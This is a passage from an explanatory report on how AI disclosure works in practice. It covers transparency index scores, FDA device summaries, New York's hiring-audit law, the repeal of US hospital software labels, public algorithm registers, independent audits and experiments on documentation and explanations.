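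Companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100 on the Index. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most open about matters that protect them or help customers use the product.

| Area | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
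| Impact, such as who uses the model and for what | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release, including terms of use and change logs | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Safeguards for later users | 75% |

Wan and colleagues think incentives explain part of the pattern. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Good test scores help sell a model, whereas published risks could help people who sue. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only four evaluated its risks before release and published the results at launch. But companies that face the same incentives scored very differently. IBM earned every point on how it built its model, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

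The average was 58 a year earlier, but part of the drop comes from changes in measurement. Only nine indicators are unchanged, 55 are new, and the team tightened others. A company could once earn a point for loosely describing its model's capabilities, but must now list those it specifically trained the model to have. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and without their low scores the 2025 average would be about 49.

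Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its computing, energy and carbon figures in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, also advised caution about the decline, and still treated this edition as current in October 2026.

The team's process created a weak version of the accountability relation that Bovens describes, because the team asked companies specific questions and they answered in public. After companies saw their first scores, they corrected or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by nearly ten points. But the team could not make companies reply. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. One company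 declined because its staff were too busy.

A market surveillance authority under the AI Act will be able to demand documentation, but much of what it learns may stay private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a broader shift towards private disclosure, and finds uneven progress among 13 organisations in documenting their models' impacts publicly. Private disclosure can be enough for an inspector, but it gives the recruiter nothing to check for herself.

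### AI medical devices

Medical devices are a closer parallel to high-risk systems under the Act, since companies cannot sell most devices in the United States without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA publishes a summary of each decision, which the manufacturer usually prepares. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries for all 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024.

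Only 49 of them, or 29.2%, gave both sensitivity, the share of sick patients a device catches, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A doctor needs both to judge how likely an alarm is to be real. In 1,000 scans, ten of them from patients with a tumour, a device with 90% sensitivity finds nine of the ten. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags about 50 healthy patients, and roughly one alarm in seven is real. If its specificity is 80%, it flags 198 healthy patients, and only one alarm in 23 is real. If the manufacturer published only the sensitivity, the doctor couldn't tell which of these applied. The 29.2% probably overstates the problem somewhat, since the two measures don't suit every device. Software that traces the outline of an organ, for example, makes no yes-or-no diagnosis.

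The summaries also often left out details of who took part in the tests. Almarie and colleagues found that 43.5% included patients' sex and 15.5% included their race or ethnicity. That is still an improvement on the summaries for 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023. Only 4.5% of those included demographic characteristics and 46.7% gave a sample size, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

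Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to read 1,227 summaries. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, which should help a hospital whose patients differ from those at any single site. The share that described prospective tests, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the cases, stayed near 10%.

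*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* covers 545 validation studies of radiology products. Researchers counted patients by age, sex or race in 392 of them, but also reported the device's results for those groups in only 77. Without those results, a hospital cannot tell how well the device worked for each group. In the other studies with counts, researchers already had most of what they needed to report them. Small samples may explain some of the omissions, since a result for 12 patients means little.

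Buyers outside the US face similar gaps. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points. Every manufacturer described its product's inputs and outputs, but only five said where they had collected the training data.

### Truth and use

Audits are fairly reliable at determining whether a document contains a piece of information. Wan and colleagues' scorers agreed on about nine cases in ten, and Li and colleagues' language model matched human readers on more than 80% of the items they checked. But auditors can rarely tell whether the information is true without something else to compare it with. An earlier review, cited by Almarie and colleagues, compared manufacturers' marketing with the uses the FDA had cleared and found that nearly a fifth of the AI devices on the US market came with claims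 that went beyond those uses.

Outsiders mostly cannot make this kind of check on large general-purpose models. Of the 12 companies in the Index that published capability tests, only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlap with the training data. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without being any better at the task, so even an accurately reported score of 90% may overstate how well the model will do at work.

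Language models are also making it easier to write a model card that looks complete. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes a system that drafts cards from a model's files and any related research paper. In a test on 48 models, 54% of the cards were entirely correct, and at least half of the rest had only one faulty section. The drafts were close in meaning to the human-written originals, but less so in sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Such a system could help developers who have tested their models but never written up the results. In the same study, only 231 of 926 English-language cards for leading models had at least 1,000 words of description. But when a program can fill in every section in minutes, a complete card is weaker evidence that anyone thought hard about where the model fails.

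An auditor also cannot tell from a card whether anyone read it. Of these studies, the one by Liang and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and report a moderate correlation between the new cards and rising weekly downloads. This suggests that some people notice documentation, although automated programs also account for some downloads. Download counts also miss the reader who would most help the woman at number 130, a vendor's engineer who reads the limitations section and decides not to download the model.

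## What happened when disclosure was made compulsory

Most model cards are voluntary, so they might have gaps only because nobody had to fill them. That explanation doesn't apply to two American rules that made disclosure compulsory. From July 2023 New York City required employers to publish audits of their hiring software, and from the start of 2025 the federal government required vendors of health-record software to describe their predictive tools. Both rules took effect before the AI Act's postponed duties, and officials have already judged both, though they judged the second very early.

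### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers in the city that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they will use the tool and which characteristics it assesses. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

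The audits centre on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool passes 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. For a program that scores people, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median.

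US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The audit also wouldn't directly detect the problem of the woman at number 130, because career gaps aren't among its categories, though it might pick up part of it if more women than men have such gaps.

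The city was relying on something close to Fung and colleagues' action cycle. Applicants would read the audits, avoid employers with bad ratios, and so push employers and vendors towards fairer tools. Applicants can do little else. They may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

The definition of a covered tool turned out to matter most. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached by other means. Two employers can therefore run identical software and have different duties. If an employer's written policy makes the software's ranking one of four equally weighted factors, the employer does not need an audit. Outsiders cannot check whether a busy recruiter actually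 gives the ranking equal weight.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers had complied. In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, they had 155 Cornell University students look for the documents as a keen job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the 391 employers came from a list of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

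The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

It is tempting to read this as a 95% rate of law-breaking, and Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can. An employer with no audit on its website might be in any of these positions:

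- it uses no such tool;
- it uses one and has never heard of the law;
- it has decided that its tool falls outside the definition;
- it is still looking for an auditor;
- it has an audit and is withholding it to avoid legal trouble;
- it notifies candidates by email or post;
- it has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some employers that disclose nothing are breaking the law and others are acting lawfully, but outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they don't know how many the law covers. When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360 that "you can sort of unilaterally opt out of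 it".

Gerchick and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a bigger search. Over 18 months they found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, which they compared with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The comparison is suggestive, but much tracking software only files applications and would not count under the law.

Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits, because a low ratio is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue for discrimination and for the federal agency that enforces employment law. The maximum fine for not publishing for a year is $547,500 for a single continuing violation, and it applies only if somebody enforces it. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for a companion study had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took its report down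 before the students began looking, and an archived copy has ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

The AI Act's scope is harder to avoid, at least for this kind of product. The employer can't get around it by declaring that the ranking is only one factor among several, because a system on the Act's high-risk list that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

### What applicants could learn from the audits

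The 18 employers had posted 13 distinct audit reports, and Wright and colleagues judged that none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Most were PDFs of tables. The students often couldn't distinguish bias audits from privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits, and only 31% of the documents they identified as bias audits were correct.

Gerchick and colleagues examined every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records. In some of those, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results didn't show how the tool treats people. Even the real records may come from other employers, since users of the same product may pool their data. Readers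 usually couldn't tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer.

Missing information did more damage. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could shift the results. If x applicants are of unknown sex, the women's true selection rate must lie between two extremes:

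women selected ÷ (women known + x) and (women selected + x) ÷ (women known + x)

In the earlier example, suppose another 50 people applied without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%. If it passed every one, the rate would be 90 out of 150, or 60%. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2, so the published 0.8 is a poor guide to the true ratio. Under this deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When the team instead assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

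Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio that low. Much of this apparent disagreement may arise because the first study counted ratios and the second counted audits. The 13 reports in the first study had about 30 ratios each. If 2% of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about half of all reports that size would contain a low one. This may not explain the whole gap, because low ratios probably cluster in a few reports and the second study had a larger and later sample. Either way, one low ratio among thirty is weak evidence of discrimination, particularly for a small group.

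In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) attribute part of the problem to the city's rules, which don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

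### Enforcement

In a December 2025 report on the law's first two years, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published material of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 problems. They also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and according to DLA Piper, 75% of those calls never reached the department.

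The department had relied on complaints, and it received very few. The low number was little reassurance, because applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using, and the helpline would probably have sent those who did find out to the wrong office. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department seldom used its arrangement for technical help from the city's technology office.

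New York's experience fits Alalawi and colleagues' model, in which fines have no effect without enforcement. It can't settle whether disclosure works when employers do disclose, because so few published audits, and did so so poorly, that hardly any applicants can have acted on one. Nobody measured discrimination before and after the law took effect, and Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

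The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and a policy statement in autumn 2026 warning companies about decisions made by algorithm. If employers start posting audits in large numbers over the next year or two while the law's text stays the same, that would be decent evidence that a lack of enforcement had been the problem.

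Other states have drawn different lessons. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, does not require a bias audit but does require a fuller notice, including the tool's trade name, the personal data it analyses and a contact at the employer. The trade name would let a rejected applicant look the product up. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and has also required notice. Of the three, only Illinois includes this prohibition in its AI provisions, so an employer there must do more about a bad result than publish it.

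### Labels for hospital software

The federal rule was aimed at professionals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software American hospitals and doctors use to keep patient records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in a Medicare scheme that affects their pay, so nearly all the large vendors seek it.

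In January 2024 ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which required vendors to supply "source attributes" for predictive tools in certified software, such as a program that estimates which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *ONC HTI-1*, an online guide for hospitals, counts 31 attributes, including the tool's output, its intended use, uses to avoid, and the data used to train and test it. Vendors had until 31 December 2024 to describe the attributes in plain language and make them available within the software, on screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

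People called these labels "model cards" or "nutrition labels". They described a tool's quality but set no minimum standard for it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach* notes that vendors had to disclose whether anyone outside the company had tested the tool, so a vendor with no outside test could apparently comply by saying so.

On 29 December 2025, when the labels had applied for just under a year, ONC proposed to abolish them. It said it had found "no publicly available evidence" that they had improved patient care, for example by exposing deficient algorithms or prompting hospitals to test the tools themselves. The proposal was also part of a wider push to cut regulation. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimated that the whole package would save vendors more than 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, but the labels belonged to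 just one of the 41 certification criteria ONC wanted to remove or revise.

ONC received more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), and the American Hospital Association was among those that asked it to keep the labels. California's attorney general objected that without them hospitals would find it harder to comply with laws against discrimination in care. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026. ONC dropped much of what it had proposed, removing 14 criteria instead of 34, but it did abolish the labels and vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, effective 28 December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC relied on vendors' accounts that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

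### The reply from the informatics profession

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health data, had responded to the proposal in February with its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026). AMIA argued that vendors had been subject to the rule for less than a year, which was too short a time to judge it, and that ONC had not explained whether it looked for evidence through a literature review or some other evaluation. It also argued that the main readers of the labels were always going to be the committees that decide which AI tools a hospital buys and then write guidance for staff, rather than doctors at the bedside.

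If the third point is right, the vendors' reports are irrelevant. A committee of eight might read a label once, reject a sepsis tool and protect every patient in the hospital, while the vendor's logs would show that almost none of the 3,000 clinicians had ever opened the label. The same argument applies to a single expert who reads on behalf of a thousand recruiters.

ONC, however, promised on its *HTI-1 Final Rule* page that clinical users would be able to get a consistent set of information about the algorithms they use and assess them for fairness and validity. Reports that clinicians ignored the labels therefore count against the rule, but they count less against the idea of documentation for hospitals. If committees are the readers, vendors could send them a document at the time of sale instead of building a link into every screen. AMIA suggests something similar, a central public repository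 of model cards. ONC instead went from requiring a display on every screen to imposing no duty at all.

AMIA cites an American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians rated information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored as useful, and 72% said the same of performance and validation data. This doesn't necessarily contradict the vendors, because people often call information useful and then leave it unread. AMIA more or less concedes this, writing that its physician members may not always look at how a model was trained but would be more likely to distrust the advice if they couldn't.

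That argument is more about trust than use. A doctor who relies on a sepsis alert because it has a label, without reading the label, is assuming that someone else has read it. This assumption is sound in a hospital with an active committee, but elsewhere the label could make an untested tool look tested.

*"Hello AI"* (Carrie Cai and colleagues, 2019), a small interview study, suggests that clinicians want information about an AI system when they are first introduced to it. The study's 21 pathologists, who were asked about an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer, wanted to know what it was good and bad at, what it was designed to do and how cautious it tended to be, much as they would want to get to know a new colleague. Clinicians need to learn this only once, so it fits better in training than in a link beside each prediction.

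### What hospitals tested for themselves

ONC had looked for a rise in local testing and said it couldn't find one. A hospital that runs a tool on its own past patients can discover faults missing from the tool's label. University of Michigan researchers did this in 2021 with a sepsis alert from Epic, a large health-record vendor, and found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, conducted before the labels were introduced. It found that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and most of those got them from their health-record vendor. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were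 more likely to run these tests.

About four in ten of the hospitals that used models, or roughly a quarter of all hospitals surveyed, had not tested the models' accuracy locally. These were probably the hospitals with the least money and staff for testing. They had the most to gain from a vendor's label, though they were perhaps the least able to interpret one, and they have the most to lose from HTI-5. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that the change shifts the work of vetting AI onto them. A large academic hospital can write disclosure into its contract, but a rural hospital with 25 beds has little leverage over a national vendor.

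There is a little evidence that the rule changed hospitals' conduct. According to one guide, *ONC HTI-1*, the rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt the model card as the format for documenting AI tools they build themselves. The guide gives no figures, but vendors' logs wouldn't capture this kind of effect.

### No evidence of an effect, and evidence of no effect

ONC's statement that there was "no publicly available evidence" of a benefit came within a year of the deadline, so it is much more likely to mean that nobody had looked for one than that researchers had looked hard and found none.

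The lack of favourable studies in the first year was only weak evidence against the labels, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a useful rule had a 5% chance of producing a published study of its benefits within a year, which seems generous given how long medical research takes. Someone who was 50% confident in the labels should drop to about 49% on learning that no such study existed. If a useful rule had a 60% chance of producing such a study within five years, and none had appeared by then, their confidence should fall from 50% to about 29%.

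Vendors had to switch the labels on for all their customers by the same date, which left no hospitals without labels for comparison. ONC could instead have had each vendor switch them on for a random half of its hospital customers in January 2025 and for the other half a year later. Both halves would have run the same tools from the same vendors, so any consistent difference between them would have come from the labels. Researchers could then have checked, in order, whether the hospital's committee opened the label, whether the hospital tested the tool, whether it changed or switched off a tool as a result, and whether patients did better.

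The figures below show how many hospitals or patients such a trial would need. They assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 61% rate comes from Nong and colleagues' survey, and the other rates are invented.

| Outcome over a year | Without labels | With labels | Needed in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tests the tool on its own patients | 61% | 71% | About 350 hospitals |
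| Hospital restricts or switches off a tool | 5% | 10% | About 430 hospitals |
| Patient with sepsis dies | 15% | 14.5% | About 79,000 patients |

A one-year trial could easily reach the numbers in the first two rows, although hospital groups that decide jointly would raise them somewhat. It could not reach the number in the last row, or could only barely, since the real total would have to be even larger to allow for differences between hospitals. ONC's standard of better patient care was therefore the hardest to meet, and the outcomes a trial could have measured were ONC's own examples, exposing deficient algorithms and prompting local tests.

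A trial like this could also have produced evidence of no effect. If the rate of local testing had differed by one percentage point between 1,000 hospitals with labels and 1,000 without, the margin of error would have been about four points either way. That would have ruled out a ten-point gain, and ONC could have justified repealing the rule. But AMIA says health systems already ask vendors for model cards before they buy, so some hospitals without labels would have got the information anyway, and the trial would have understated the information's effect.

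ONC's case for the repeal deserves a fairer hearing than AMIA gives it. Regulators can't keep every costly rule until somebody proves it useless, and supporters of a mandate should arguably plan its evaluation when they write it, which the previous administration didn't do. But AMIA points out that vendors had already built the labels by the time of the repeal, so abolishing them saved only the cost of upkeep. Hospitals may not see much of that saving. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) quotes ONC's assumption that vendors will invest the money in innovation "rather than directly reduce costs on their end users".

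Because of the repeal, researchers can see from 28 December which vendors keep their labels without a legal duty, and whether hospitals that lose the labels test their tools less. ONC has said that it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, so it might still use such a study.

### Registers of government algorithms

Governments have also imposed disclosure on themselves. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, began in 2021 as a voluntary scheme. In February 2024 ministers said that central government departments must use it. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since that announcement. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025.

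The Dutch national register opened in December 2022 and grew to several hundred entries within two years, but many of them describe simpler software with no AI in it. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI, and they reported 433 systems, of which only about 5% were in the register. The Court also found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, so they would have had little to write about those systems in any case.

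The best-documented readers of both registers were looking for gaps. British MPs and journalists, and Dutch state auditors, counted entries to judge how seriously departments took the duty. This is closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than anything an applicant did with a New York bias audit, because a parliamentary committee can summon a senior official and ask why an entry is missing. But finding missing entries depends on someone having a second list to compare with the register. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, built one, largely from freedom of information requests.

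It is much harder to see how the registers would help a person affected by a decision. Someone whose benefit claim stalls would have to suspect that an algorithm was involved, know which agency ran it, and find the entry, which would describe the system in general, not her claim. In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), a critique of the Amsterdam and Helsinki city registers, Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen warn of "ethics theater", in which a tidy list makes AI in public services look normal and draws attention away from whether a city should use it.

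New York City has a similar scheme for its own agencies under a separate law. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. A spokesman said the latest annual report listed a record number, but the list doesn't show whether agencies are using more algorithms or reporting them more honestly.

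### Audits by outsiders

In all these schemes, the organisation under scrutiny decides what to disclose, or at least who gets to look. The best-known evidence that publicity can change AI products comes from a case where the companies controlled neither. *Gender Shades*, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three companies' products did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the paper named the companies.

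Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate on darker-skinned women, first audit | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
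| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, still had roughly the same error rates as the other three had before. The study was small, and there are other possible explanations for this pattern. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The named companies also knew which test they had done badly on, and could have tuned their software to do well on similar photographs without fixing it for everyone else.

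The products Raji and Buolamwini tested are long out of date, but the conditions that made their audit work still matter. They needed nobody's permission, because anyone could buy access to the software. They used the same photographs for every company, so the figures were comparable, whereas a reader of two New York bias audits may be comparing one based on real applicants with one based on random numbers. The companies' engineers could also fix the fault. None of these conditions holds for the recruiter's program. An outsider can't easily run thousands of applications through an employer's private system, and there is no agreed answer to who should have ranked higher.

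Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed the field in *AI auditing* (2024) and concluded that only some audit studies lead to the accountability their authors want. Amazon at first disputed the findings of Raji and Buolamwini's audit. It paused police use of its face recognition software in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, and it is hard to say how much the audit contributed to the pause.

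The strongest evidence on paid auditors comes from outside AI, in a study that Wright and colleagues cite when they warn about false reporting. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers and the state regulator then assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone re-measure a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

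New York's hiring law uses the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The auditor must be independent of the employer and the vendor, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work until the Comptroller's review.

The same question applies to the audits that the largest AI companies have agreed to. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by the end of the year, under voluntary commitments made to the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may have to begin without them. Outside auditors could at least examine the internal workings of systems that Raji and Buolamwini would have had to test without such access. But if each company chooses its own auditor, pays it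 directly and decides what to publish, the Gujarat experiment suggests that the audits will understate problems.

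## Experiments on documentation, explanations and warnings

Too few people read New York's bias audits or the hospital labels to show whether reading about an AI system leads to better decisions. Researchers can test this by giving information to one group, withholding it from another and comparing their decisions. Most of these experiments test explanations of why a program produced a particular output. Far fewer seem to test the instructions for use that Article 13 requires, so the evidence on instructions begins with manuals for other products.

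### Who reads the manual

Alethea Blackler and colleagues concluded in *Life Is Too Short to RTFM* (2016) that most people don't read manuals, at least for things they buy for themselves. They surveyed 170 people over seven years and followed 15 for six months through diaries and interviews, according to *Users prefer learning from their mistakes than reading product documentation*, a blog post by the software company Helppier. Software designers had met the same problem decades earlier. Sarkar (2023) traces it to John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson's "paradox of the active user", in which users make little progress because they would rather try things out in a program than read about it.

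Professionals are a closer comparison for the recruiter. In interviews for *Designing for Knowledge Generalization in Medical Device Instructions Among Health Care Professionals*, health workers called a device's instructions essential when they were first learning to use it, but expected to stop using them after that because their work left little opportunity to look things up. The researchers warn that some may skip the instructions from the start because they already know similar devices.

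*Xpert HIV-1 qual point-of-care testing for HIV early infant diagnosis in Tanzania* gives figures from a small group of workers on their use of the manual for a machine that tests infants for HIV. Nine of 13 workers at primary clinics and five of 11 at secondary clinics said they had never used the manual, while all the laboratory staff used it often. Eleven of the 15 clinic workers who rated the manual's clarity found it easy to understand, but at least five of those 15 must have never used it. Clarity ratings are evidently weak evidence that people have read a document.

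Model cards may fare no better. A practitioner in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) said that some people read documentation straight through and others only when they run into a challenge, and wondered how many would read a full card in advance while on the job. Waiting for a problem suits a machine that stops working better than a ranking program, whose wrong rankings look just like its right ones. The recruiter has no reason to consult the instructions unless she already suspects that the woman at number 130 was ranked wrongly.

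### A test with radiologists

Few published experiments appear to have given professionals something like instructions for an AI system and then measured their decisions. This gap is serious because the duty in Article 13 depends on instructions affecting decisions. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) probably came closest in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*. They gave 20 radiologists from seven Dutch medical centres a tutorial on a program that finds lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans. The tutorial used three example scans to show an obvious cancer, false alarms and nodules that the program had missed.

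The radiologists' average score on 11 questions about the program's abilities rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it. Their stated trust in the program did not change significantly. Using the program on seven more scans did not improve their understanding further. This supports teaching people about a system before they start using it, although seven scans is not much experience.

The experiment could not show whether the better understanding led to better decisions, because every radiologist received a tutorial. Half got a version with a quiz and feedback, and they used the program's advice about as often as the others. All seven test scans came from patients with lung cancer, so the experiment also could not show how the radiologists would treat bad advice about a healthy person. Several of the researchers worked for Philips, which makes medical imaging equipment.

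### What a check on comprehension would involve

Article 13 requires instructions that deployers can comprehend, and a provider could try to find out whether they do. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, set out what that would mean for hiring software. Working with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 requirements and 488 questions for vendors. The questions on comprehension include:

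- how the vendor checked its idea of sufficient transparency with actual recruiters;
- what level of AI literacy the instructions demand;
- whether recruiters can carry out the advice on handling a drop in accuracy, and how much work it takes;
- how recruiters learn that two applicants' scores are too close to tell apart;
- which drills or usability studies demonstrate that overseers can spot anomalies and override the system;
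- what evidence there is that measures against automation bias work.

Some of these questions are much harder to satisfy than others. Punzi and colleagues suggest surveys after deployment as one way to verify that recruiters interpret the output correctly, and a vendor might settle for that, but a survey would record only how well recruiters think they understand the output. The questions about drills and about comparing versions of the interface come much closer to an experiment. Punzi and colleagues leave evaluation of the toolkit itself to future work.

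A vendor could run a proper test fairly cheaply. For example, it could give every recruiter the same 200 applications, with a suitable applicant who has a long career gap placed at number 130. Half the recruiters would get instructions with only the program's overall error rate, and the other half would also get the rate for people with career gaps. The vendor would then count how many in each half open file 130 and move the applicant up. If 20% of the first half and 40% of the second would do this, about 80 recruiters in each half would give the vendor an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The pile should also contain unsuitable applicants with career gaps whom the program correctly ranked low, because otherwise a recruiter who promoted everyone with a gap would get a perfect score.

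### Explanations

Researchers have tested explanations much more thoroughly, and early experiments were discouraging. In a study first circulated in 2018, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely, and seeing the workings made people worse at correcting large mistakes. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how people check chatbots' answers, treats it as an established risk that explanations can raise reliance without improving the decisions people and AI make together.

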